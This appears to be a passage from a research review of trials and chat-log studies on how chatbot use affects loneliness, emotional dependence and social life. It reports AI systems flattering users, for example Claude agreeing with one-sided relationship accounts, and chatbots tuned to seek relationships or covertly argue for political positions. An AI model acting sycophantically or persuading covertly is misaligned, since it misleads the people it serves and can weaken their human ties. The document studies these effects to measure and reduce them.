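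Relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel slightly better straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, but this benefit faded over the month.

People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The emotional conversations may not have been harmful, though, because people who had them did no worse than the single-session group, while people who discussed policy did a little better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the time spent on emotional conversations would have been better spent on something else. This is only a reasonable guess, since it depends on the comparison between the two studies.

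The largest effects were on what people thought AI was. On a scale from "tool" to "friend", relationship-seeking versions moved people 14.5 points towards "friend", although most still placed the chatbot nearer to "tool". People who used these versions were also more inclined to say that AI assistants seem conscious (by 11.0 points) and that they really are conscious (by 4.9). A single session had no lasting effect on the belief that they really are. Measuring only loneliness and mood would have missed these differences, because the versions had similar effects on both.

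### Voice, text and time spent

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reports another four-week trial, in which 981 American adults used ChatGPT running on GPT-4o. People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, but this finding is easy to misread.

The researchers randomly assigned people to type, to speak with a formal and neutral voice, or to speak with a voice instructed to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating". They also randomly assigned the type of conversation. Some people chose their own topics, some received a personal prompt each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and some received an impersonal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Combining the modes and conversation types made nine groups. Everyone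 had to talk to the AI for at least five minutes a day but could continue for as long as they liked.

The team measured loneliness, contact with friends and family, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, such as losing sleep over it or failing to cut down. They analysed the results in two ways, both controlling for how long people had talked each day. One analysis used all the weekly measurements and accounted for how a person's answers tend to resemble their earlier ones. It showed no significant difference between modes or types of conversation on any of the four outcomes.

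The other analysis looked at people's final-week scores, adjusting for their earlier scores, and did find differences. People who used either voice were slightly less lonely (0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale) and less emotionally dependent (0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale) than those who used text. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less dependent than those who had open-ended ones.

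The evidence for these differences is weaker than it looks. Each person has only one final score, but the published standard errors are consistent with 4,905 observations, five for each of the 981 people. Counting each person five times makes an estimate seem more precise than it is. With one observation per person, the standard error for the effect of voice on loneliness would be about 0.03 instead of 0.014, and a difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance.

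Holding time constant also makes the randomised groups less comparable, because the mode affected how long people talked. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.6 with the neutral one and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who spent six minutes a day in the text and engaging voice groups therefore means comparing text users who were keener than most of their group with typical users of the engaging voice.

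The finding about heavy use has a similar problem, because Fang and colleagues randomised the mode and the topic but not the time people spent with the chatbot. People who spent one standard deviation more time with it scored 0.03 points higher for loneliness, 0.05 lower for contact with other people and 0.11 higher for emotional dependence. But if a participant's best friend moved away in the second week, she might have become lonelier and talked to the chatbot more as a result. Adjusting for her loneliness at the start would not correct for this, because the friend left later. The link between heavy use and loneliness is therefore a correlation, even though it comes from a randomised trial. To test whether time itself does harm, researchers would have to assign some people to talk for five minutes and others for thirty.

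Over the month, the average participant became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people. Neither change is much evidence of ChatGPT's effect, because every group used it. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both.

Several features of the trial would have made harm hard to find. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 provided usable data to the end, and people who found the chatbot upsetting may have been among those who left. The team first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so the baseline would have included any dependence that formed within days. Average dependence at that point was only 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

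Voice may also have benefited from novelty. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a companion account of the same trial, reports that nearly 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before. The modes also differed in what the chatbot said, so it would be hard to attribute any difference between these groups to the sound of a voice. An LLM judge rated 47% of the chatbot's messages as empathetic in text, 43% with the engaging voice and 29% with the neutral one. With the engaging voice, the chatbot failed to notice that a user was uncomfortable or wanted space in 14% of messages, compared with 3% in text.

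### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim and colleagues varied sycophancy in a trial of 1,364 Americans, the fourth of their studies on support from AI and from other people. Participants had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no study chatbot. All three chatbots were versions of GPT-4o. To make the neutral one, the team had the model write a reply, then removed any approval in a second pass.

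The topics involved choices that may be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, so sycophancy had a good chance to matter. Its effects would presumably be smaller for someone who mostly asks a chatbot for recipes.

The sycophantic group was less satisfied with real-world social interactions than the neutral group (*d* = 0.20), but did not spend measurably less time with other people (*d* = −0.03). The woman in the running example might ring her sister just as often but enjoy it a little less. Perhaps she would eventually ring less often, but three weeks is too short to find out.

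Social satisfaction may have dropped because people compare, without noticing, how well the chatbot and other people understand them. In the neutral group, participants felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points on average. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13 points. That group did not feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did, so most of the difference came from feeling more understood by the chatbot. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. However, the trial did not randomise the gap itself, and people who are already unhappy with their friends may be quicker to feel that a chatbot understands them.

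Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome that Ibrahim and colleagues listed before the trial began, not one of the four outcomes they set out to test. The sycophantic and neutral groups differed clearly on only one of those four, how inclined people were to take personal problems to AI compared with friends and family. Feeling understood by other people, willingness to admit that one might be wrong, and rating oneself above the average person did not change significantly. The satisfaction result is interesting but needs to be replicated.

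People in both groups felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went by, and this feeling grew faster in the sycophantic group. Kirk and colleagues found the opposite. Timing may partly explain the difference, because Kirk and colleagues first asked about this at the end of the first week and so would have missed an early rise. But Ibrahim and colleagues' participants were still becoming more positive in later weeks, so timing can't fully explain it. The trials also used different models, and half of the British participants spent the month debating policy, which gives a chatbot fewer chances to show understanding.

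### Memory and personalisation

People in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial came to feel understood by chatbots that remembered nothing about them from one conversation to the next. Two of the trials tested whether memory strengthens this feeling, and it mostly did not.

Kirk and colleagues gave the chatbot memory for half of their participants by having GPT-4o summarise each conversation and adding the summaries to the chatbot's instructions. Asked whether the chatbot seemed to remember earlier conversations, these participants gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100, compared with 33.0 among those without memory. Memory had no significant effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot, or on their emotional and social health. But it moved their ratings 3.0 points towards seeing the chatbot as a friend and 4.5 points towards saying that AI seems conscious.

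One reason may be that people can mistake warmth for memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with relationship-seeking versions rated it 13 points more personalised than those with colder versions did.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial focused on personalisation. The 992 participants first filled in a long questionnaire about their personality, habits and life, then asked a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had summaries of their earlier conversations, another group's had a profile based on the questionnaire, and the third group's had no personal information.

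The groups had similar results on most outcomes. In all three, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session, found it more competent and useful, and described their conversations as more intimate. After five days, average closeness ratings were 4.16 without personalisation, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile.

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that repeated exposure mattered more than personalisation. That is probably right, but they randomised only personalisation, not the number of sessions. Everyone in the analysis completed all five sessions, so they inferred the effect of exposure from a trend over time. The topic also changed from day to day, and some topics may have invited more intimacy than others. A group that had one conversation and answered the same questions five days later would have helped to separate these influences.

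The exceptions mostly concern advice and what people revealed. After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to follow the chatbot's advice than the group without personalisation (*d* = −0.35 with memory and −0.41 with the profile). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. That could explain the result in the profile group, but it doesn't fit the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. That chatbot did have instructions on how to personalise its replies, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the different instructions may be responsible. By the end of the week, the gap had narrowed in the profile group.

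Memory may also lead people to reveal more than they realise. The number of personal details in the transcripts rose faster over the week in the memory group than in the group without personalisation. But the memory group did not report more intimate conversations than the others, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the difference.

The profile group ended the week more comfortable asking human experts for advice than the group without personalisation (*d* = 0.29). Akbulut and colleagues report that this comfort held steady in the profile group and fell in the other two. They speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so competes with people. Nobody has tested that explanation, and the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether comfort would have fallen anyway.

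The two trials agree on the main point despite using different models, topics and lengths. Akbulut and colleagues designed theirs to detect effects of about *d* = 0.30, so they could have missed smaller ones. Kirk and colleagues had about a thousand people in each memory condition and could have detected effects less than half that size. But both teams implemented memory as summaries in the chatbot's instructions, drawn from no more than a month of conversations. The results may not hold for a companion that remembers someone's divorce and what helped them through it.

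### How the trials compare

Participants in all of these trials spent little time in total talking with the AI. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked for 100 to 200 minutes over the whole month, and Fang and colleagues' for about 150, which is less than committed social users of AI average in a week.

Researchers also can't assume that people received the treatment assigned to them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a longer field experiment, with 3,160 people, in which an AI assistant covertly argued for one side of a political question. On universal basic income, only 44% of the people assigned to the covert persuasion had any conversation in which the assistant made its case, and the average was 1.2 conversations in eight weeks. The small effect on views is a fair estimate of how such an assistant would affect a population that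 uses it this way, but it is less informative about how the arguments affect someone who hears them. If the persuasion affected only the people it reached, the effect on them would be about 2.3 times the average for everyone assigned to it.

The effect sizes in the four main trials are not directly comparable. Kirk and colleagues mostly report points on 100-point scales, while Fang and colleagues use short scales on which a tenth of a point is a lot. Ibrahim and colleagues calculate *d* by dividing the gap in ratings by how much people differ from one another. Akbulut and colleagues divide only by the variation left after their statistical model accounts for other factors, including, for daily measures, stable differences between people. This smaller divisor can produce a larger *d* from the same gap.

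| Trial | What the researchers varied | Length and contact | Main differences between groups | Outcomes with little or no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirk and colleagues | Five doses of relationship-seeking; emotional or policy topics; memory or none | 4 weeks, 5–10 minutes each weekday; 2,028 people | Warm versus cold versions, on 100-point scales: engagement +7.4, separation distress +6.0, seeing the chatbot as a friend +14.5 | Emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) and social health (0.04) |
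| Fang and colleagues | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; open-ended, personal or impersonal topics | 28 days, 5.3 minutes a day on average; 981 people | Voice versus text: at most 0.11 points on a five-point scale, and only in the analysis of final scores | All four outcomes in the analysis of weekly measurements |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none | 3 weeks, 12 conversations; 1,364 people | Sycophantic versus neutral: lower satisfaction with social interactions (*d* = 0.20); weaker preference for human over AI advice (*d* = 0.19) | Time spent with others (*d* = −0.03) |
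| Akbulut and colleagues | Memory, questionnaire profile or no personalisation | 5 days, 15–20 minutes a day; 992 people | Versus no personalisation: less willingness to follow advice at first (*d* = −0.35 and −0.41); with the profile, more comfort asking human experts (*d* = 0.29) | Closeness to the chatbot (*d* = 0.03 with memory, 0.08 with the profile) |

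## Trials that compare AI use with human contact, other activities or abstaining

In three of these four trials, every participant talked to a chatbot, so the results can't show whether people would have been better off ringing a friend, doing a crossword or going to bed early. To find out, researchers need a comparison group that does something else, and the answer depends heavily on what that group does.

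Suppose the woman who writes to a chatbot every night would score 30 on a 100-point loneliness scale after talking to it, 40 after an evening alone and 20 after ringing her sister. The chatbot then leaves her 10 points less lonely than an evening alone would, and 10 points lonelier than a phone call would. Neither figure shows what would happen if she gave it up, because that depends on how she would spend the time. If she rang her sister one evening in five and spent the others alone, her average score would be:

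0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 36

She would be lonelier without the chatbot. But if she rang her sister three evenings in five, her average would be 28, and she would be slightly better off without the chatbot.

A comparison group that does nothing special is useful because people's scores often change without help. In *Anna vs. Judith*, a trial of two AI-guided therapies for social anxiety, symptoms improved by *d* = 0.79 with one therapy and 0.72 with the other, but they also improved by 0.54 among people on the waiting list. At the end of treatment, neither therapy had a statistically significant advantage over waiting. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports a small trial with British patients who were waiting for talking therapy. Their depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with an AI app called Wysa and 2.59 points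 without it.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot, a stranger or YouTube

In an April 2023 experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had groups of online workers spend 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3 and played a talkative companion called Jessie. Participants rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and after.

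| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Talking to a chatbot | 54 | 33.51 | 26.75 | −6.76 |
| Talking to a person | 46 | 38.40 | 31.29 | −7.11 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.89 | 28.82 | −3.07 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.19 | 46.10 | +4.91 |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by 11.7 points more than doing nothing and 3.7 points more than YouTube, but no more than a conversation with a stranger.

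Doing nothing is an unusual alternative, though, because few people would choose to spend an evening sitting without a device, a person or a pet. Participants who had to do this for 15 minutes became lonelier, and that increase accounts for 4.9 of the 11.7 points.

The groups were also small. Based on the published figures, chance could explain the chatbot's advantage over YouTube. De Freitas and colleagues describe the chatbot and the stranger as "on par", but the chatbot's effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 points worse than the stranger's to about 6 points better, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable difference in either direction. They also excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited because those people failed comprehension checks, although the results were similar with them included.

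### A week of conversations

A year later, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a newer version of Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week. This version ran on GPT-4 and remembered earlier conversations. The control group only answered the loneliness questions each day. In the chatbot group, 314 people finished the week, compared with 362 in the control group.

Chatbot users rated their loneliness at 36.6 on average before a conversation and 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and smaller but steady over the next six, so people did not seem to get used to the relief within a week. After talking to the chatbot, they were also about 5.5 points less lonely than the control group.

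The control group also became less lonely, by about 1.4 points a day, or roughly 8.5 points over the week. That is more than the drop after a typical conversation. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may have found the daily questions caring. Without the control group, researchers could easily have credited the chatbot with the whole decline.

There is little sign that the relief lasted until the next day, which would have made chatbot users less lonely than the control group before each conversation. Their loneliness before a conversation averaged 36.6 over the week, while the control group averaged 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. The 2024 working paper's abstract reports that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", but the abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), refers to "momentary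 reductions in loneliness after use", which fits the data better.

### A chatbot or another student

A 15-minute conversation with a stranger in an experiment is a poor stand-in for human contact, because the two people will never speak again. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial that gave the human relationship more time. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to spend two weeks either texting another first-year student they didn't know, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry each day. Li's team had designed Sam to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend.

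Only the students who texted another person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports a reduction of about 9%, compared with about 2% for the chatbot and the journal. Short conversations were enough. Gizmodo reported that students had to send only one message a day and exchanged about eight to ten on average.

The journal is a better control than doing nothing because it also gave students a small daily task and a chance to reflect. If just being asked every day how they are makes people feel less lonely, it should have done so in all three groups. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing an entry.

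Li thinks students may have needed the chance to give support as well as receive it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond in kind to a person. This explanation is reasonable, but the trial did not test it. A fellow student is also a potential friend who takes the same exams and could meet in person. The students who texted a peer were the most likely to keep texting after the study, so some of them may have felt less lonely because they were making a friend. To separate these explanations, researchers could pair students with strangers in another country, or give the chatbot problems of its own for the student to help with.

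### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants uploaded timestamped screenshots as proof, and the 155 who finished did their task an average of 6.6 days a week.

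The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health, a measure that covers friendships, family relationships and belonging. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.45 or more. The result makes a large effect of ten minutes a day unlikely, but the trial could have missed a benefit or harm of the size that most of the longer trials report.

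The groups did differ in how much they wanted company, support or someone to talk to. After one week, Replika users averaged 1.95 on a five-point scale and word-game players 1.46. The gap was similar after two weeks and no longer significant after three. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a greater desire to connect with others, which could be good if it leads someone to ring a friend, or bad if talking to Replika leaves people feeling needier.

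They also examined anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities such as feelings or consciousness to something nonhuman. People who wanted company more at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, usually for the better. Statistically, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reporting an effect. Lonelier people were no more likely than others to see Replika as humanlike, so wanting company seems to matter more here than loneliness.

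It is less clear that seeing Replika as humanlike changed anyone's relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had larger effects on their social lives, but this perception did not predict their scores on the separate social health questionnaire. Guingrich and Graziano did not randomly assign how humanlike Replika seemed, and someone who enjoys the app may give generous answers about both its human qualities and its influence. In the word-game group, people who attributed more human qualities to the games also reported larger social effects, although the link was weaker. Games like Wordle presumably did not affect relationships by seeming conscious, so part of the correlation probably reflects how people answer questionnaires.

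Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it for at least a few days, compared with 62% of the word-game players. These users tried Replika because a researcher asked them to, so the result is less informative about people who seek out a companion for themselves.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can ask half of a group of existing AI users to stop, instead of asking non-users to start. This is easier to justify ethically because it removes a possible cause of harm rather than adding one. Economists have used these deactivation experiments to study social media. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day.

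One trial randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked for messages sent from each participant's ChatGPT account on any device. Most participants were not using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations.

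Compared with the one-day group, people who gave up AI for two weeks became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations (*β* = −0.10). They also reported more social support and more frequent in-person contact (*β* = 0.18). In daily surveys, the difference between the groups in how many people they interacted with grew over the two weeks. Their mood and general well-being did not improve significantly, and they did not spend measurably more or less time working.

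The difference in loneliness was still present two weeks after people could use AI again (*β* = −0.16). This estimate is larger than the first, but it comes from the 442 people who answered the follow-up, and chance could easily explain the increase. The published figures are consistent with an effect of about 0.01 to 0.19 standard deviations during the two weeks without AI. Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more. Statistically significant estimates tend to be too large when a trial is too small to detect the true effect reliably, so a repeat might well find a smaller difference.

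Still, it is surprising that removing a tool used mostly for work had any effect on loneliness. The participants' own accounts suggest how this could happen. Some turned to other people instead of ChatGPT, asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. Small requests like these can keep people in touch, even when the person asking mainly wants an answer.

However, only 7.7% of the written accounts explicitly mentioned turning to people for help or company that the writer would otherwise have sought from AI. About 19% described seeking more interaction in general, 9% mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions, and 42% reported little or no change in their social lives. The average effect could therefore come from large changes in a minority of people, or from changes too small for most people to notice.

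Zhao and colleagues also found that people who socialised more after one week were less lonely at the end of the trial, as were people who had become more satisfied with their social lives. This fits the idea that AI had displaced human contact, but the team did not randomly assign how much people socialised.

The effect was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how many minutes a day they used it. Perhaps it takes time for people to stop asking others for help. Early adopters may also differ from recent ones, for example in their jobs.

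### What participants knew and who stayed

Drug trials can use a dummy pill to hide who is receiving the treatment, but people who give up ChatGPT for two weeks know they are doing so. Participants may have guessed that the researchers expected them to feel better, made an effort to see people, or remembered their social lives more favourably. The control group's one day of abstaining was meant to reduce this problem by letting everyone feel they had taken part in a study of giving up AI. But people in that group still knew they had started using it again the next day.

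One result suggests this concern is real. Two weeks after the trial, people in the 14-day group said they were using AI much less than the one-day group did (*β* = −0.43 for time), but the ChatGPT records shared by 326 people showed no significant difference. Usage may have varied too much from person to person for the records to reveal one, and they did not cover other AI products. Alternatively, people who had given up AI for two weeks may have begun to describe themselves as light users. If their answers about AI use shifted like this, their answers about loneliness could have too.

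People in the 14-day group also earned an $80 bonus for complying, while those in the one-day group earned $5.71. This may be why about 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, even though a longer abstention might drive more people away. If lonely people in the one-day control group were more likely to leave because they had little to gain by staying, those who remained would look less lonely than the full group, and the trial would understate the benefit of giving up AI. If sociable people were more likely to leave because they had other things to do, the trial would overstate the benefit. Zhao and colleagues used two statistical methods to adjust for missing data and got similar estimates, but these methods can only correct for differences that the surveys captured.

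Everyone in the trial had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week. People unwilling to do that presumably did not sign up, and they may include many of those for whom AI is a close companion.

### Apps designed to improve well-being

The best evidence of benefit comes from apps that suggest activities as well as offering conversation. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Flourish, a well-being app in which a chatbot called Sunnie talks to users about their mood and suggests activities such as keeping a journal or complimenting someone. In autumn 2024, 486 students at three American colleges and universities either received the app, with instructions to use it at least two days a week, or went on a waiting list.

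After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive emotion than the others (*d* = 0.33). Both groups became less lonely over the term, the app group slightly faster. The app group also did slightly better on belonging, resilience, mindfulness and a measure of how well life was going overall. Depression, anxiety, stress and negative emotion did not differ significantly between the groups.

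The individual results are fairly fragile. The team tested eight main outcomes and found six significant differences, with *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.05. None of the six would remain significant after the correction for multiple tests that Zhao and colleagues used for their secondary outcomes. All six favour the app, but this is weaker evidence of an effect than it would be if the outcomes were unrelated. A student who feels cheerful for any reason will probably also report more belonging and resilience.

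Two of the trial's six authors, including the first, work for Flourish's developer and sit on its board. A third, De Freitas, who also led the research on loneliness and AI companions, advises the company and holds shares in it. The three authors who recruited the students and collected the data declared no conflicts of interest, and the team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data. These steps make it harder to hide an unwelcome result, but the trial still used a waiting list as its comparison. Cachia and colleagues acknowledge that some of the benefit may come from feeling supported or from students giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, rather than from anything specific to the app.

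Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, provide stronger evidence and declare no conflicts of interest. They gave half of 1,964 psychologically distressed Mexican women access to Mindsurf, an app with an AI chatbot, a mood diary and exercises drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy, and had the other half wait six months. Over that time, access improved mental health by 0.29 standard deviations. It also made women 35% more likely to have attended psychotherapy in the previous month, so the app does not seem to have replaced human care.

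Most of the women stopped using Mindsurf long before the trial ended. Fewer than 10% were still active at six months, and total use averaged about four hours. The benefits still lasted, perhaps because the women kept practising what they had learned, such as breathing exercises and sleep routines. A company that judged the app by time spent on it would have considered it a failure despite these benefits.

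Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* describes a trial that randomly assigned 995 distressed students to an AI chatbot called Kai, in-person group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, Kai's users had improved modestly more than both other groups in anxiety, well-being and life satisfaction. In depression, they had improved more than the waiting list but not more than the therapy group. These results are compatible with what Li's team found about texting. Discussing one's problems in front of strangers at a fixed time is very different from texting another new student, and the trial mostly measured symptoms rather than loneliness.

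### How all these results can be true

The trials' results don't conflict, because they measured different things. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness within minutes of a conversation, while Li's team measured it after two weeks of conversations. The students who talked to Sam showed both patterns, since their mood improved after a chat but their loneliness fell no more than it did with the journal. Similarly, the woman may feel better every night when she closes the app and still be as lonely in the eighth week as in the first.

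The trials also differ in how much human contact AI use might displace. Ten minutes with Replika instead of ten minutes of Wordle probably displaces few conversations with other people, but an assistant that someone consults all day may displace many short ones. A brief daily chat might therefore have no noticeable effect on loneliness, while relying on AI for everything might make people slightly lonelier. Giving up AI is also not simply the reverse of starting to use it. Zhao and colleagues' participants had to change their routines at short notice, and for two weeks they had a good excuse to ask others for help.

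What people would do without a chatbot depends on who they are. First-year students live among hundreds of others who are also looking for friends, so they have good alternatives. Dunn points out that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults, who might otherwise spend the evening alone. The women in the Mexican trial had low or middle incomes and were already in distress, so they had more room to improve than the students Cachia and colleagues recruited, mainly through psychology courses and a research participation scheme.

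The effect on loneliness also depends on the chatbot. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots for 15 minutes. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with an unemotional assistant, but did not fall with a chatbot that could only do simple tasks such as arithmetic. People felt far more heard by the companion, and feeling heard explained more of its advantage than its perceived competence did. Sam was also a caring listener, so being heard may be enough to reduce loneliness for an hour but not for two weeks. Flourish and Mindsurf also encouraged people to do things away from the chatbot, and their benefits lasted for weeks or months. Neither team compared the full app with its chatbot alone, so the trials don't show whether these activities made the difference.

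A deactivation trial with people who use AI mainly as a companion could find that stopping helps or harms them. Zhao and colleagues' participants mostly lost a source of answers, which a colleague or relative could often replace. Someone who confides in an AI every night would lose a confidant, and might call a relative instead or talk to nobody.

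## Observing real users through chat logs, surveys and case reports

People who confide in an AI every night are unlikely to join a trial that might take it away, so researchers mostly learn about them by analysing chat logs, running surveys and collecting reports from people who came to harm.

### Reading conversations by machine

AI companies hold by far the largest collections of real conversations. If a language model reads these conversations, the companies can study them without employees reading anyone's messages. Phang and colleagues ran about 36 million automated classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*.

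Each classifier is an LLM judge that answers one question, such as whether the chatbot called the user by a pet name like "honey". Five broad classifiers first check a conversation for signs of loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use or dependence. If a relevant one is positive, the program runs some of 20 narrower classifiers, which look for signs such as affection or requests for support. The study stored only the resulting labels, linked to an internal user number.

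This protects privacy, but it also prevents anyone from reading the conversation behind a surprising label. The team tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples and treats the results as a rough description of how people use ChatGPT. Anything the five broad classifiers miss never reaches the narrower ones.

The team focused on heavy users of Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people speak with ChatGPT, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. Each day, they added the 1,000 people who sent the most voice messages to the group, and no one was later removed. For three months, they followed the roughly 6,000 members who held more than 80% of their conversations in English.

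Even among these heavy users, most people triggered most classifiers in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. Emotional signs appeared regularly in the top tenth, and for a small number of people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. An average across the whole platform would have hidden this group almost completely.

The researchers also fitted a trend line to the share of emotional conversations for each person who had used the voice mode on at least 14 days. Most lines were flat or sloped down, but a minority sloped up. The downward slopes may partly reflect how people entered the study, since an exceptional day is usually followed by more ordinary ones. The team knew nothing about users' lives, so it couldn't tell whether an upward slope was due to the chatbot or to an event such as a divorce.

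The team also ran a short survey, which drew 4,076 responses, 1,743 from heavy users and the rest from a random sample of people who used the voice mode. The two groups gave similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. About 400 respondents had enough English conversations for the team to classify. Among them, those who called ChatGPT a friend also had more conversations labelled as affectionate or support-seeking, which is some evidence that the classifiers measure what they are meant to.

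Chat logs can be misleading about causes. In a separate sample of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text. But in the linked trial, which randomly assigned people to type or speak, the chatbot's own emotional signals were most common in text. On the open platform, people who want company probably choose to speak, which could explain the difference in the logs even if talking aloud doesn't make the exchange more emotional.

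### Sycophancy in requests for advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses similar tools to study one behaviour more closely. Shen, Carter and colleagues started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept those from distinct users, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these (6%), the user wanted advice about what to do in their own life. Health and careers each accounted for about a quarter of the requests, and relationships for 12%.

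An LLM judge found sycophancy in 9% of the advice conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up about an eighth of the conversations but a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical case, Claude heard only the user's account and agreed that the other person was in the wrong. The woman who writes about her partner every night is in the same situation.

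Anthropic links the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations partly to pressure from users. People pushed back against Claude in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But if pushback had the same effect on every subject, the extra 6 percentage points would raise the sycophancy rate by only about half a point. Most of the difference must come from something else, such as Claude reacting more strongly to pushback about relationships or having only the user's side of the story.

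The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also has only one person's account. It can assess whether Claude's verdict was too confident given that account, but not whether the partner really was to blame.

Anthropic then used the patterns it had found to write practice conversations for training. It tested the next models by giving them the first part of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, although other changes between the two models may have contributed. Observing real conversations showed Anthropic which subjects and kinds of pressure to simulate, which it could not have learned from simulated users alone.

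Chat logs don't show what happens after a conversation ends. In 22% of the conversations, people mentioned having sought support elsewhere, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would otherwise have asked. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after they receive advice.

### Conversations that users donate

Researchers outside the companies can ask users to share their chat histories. This method, called data donation, lets researchers compare what people write to a chatbot with how they say they are doing. *The Rise of AI Companions: Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), is the largest such study of companion use. It surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. For an extra $20, 237 of them also donated chats, providing 4,664 sessions with about 100 messages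 each.

The researchers measured companionship in three ways and got very different results. When people had to pick one main reason for using chatbots, 11.8% chose companionship. When they described their favourite chatbot in their own words, 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner". Among the donors, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classed as companionship. Some of these conversations are fiction, since people on Character.AI often act out stories, and a declaration of love in a role-play may not express real feelings. But the results also suggest that people who come for entertainment often end up with something that resembles a relationship.

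By all three measures, people who used chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being than others who used them equally intensively. The regression coefficient, *β*, was −0.48 for those who named companionship as their main reason, −0.32 for those who described a companion, and −0.27 for the share of donated sessions about companionship. The first coefficient shrinks to −0.22 in a model that adjusts for how many close friends and relatives people have but not for how intensively they use chatbots.

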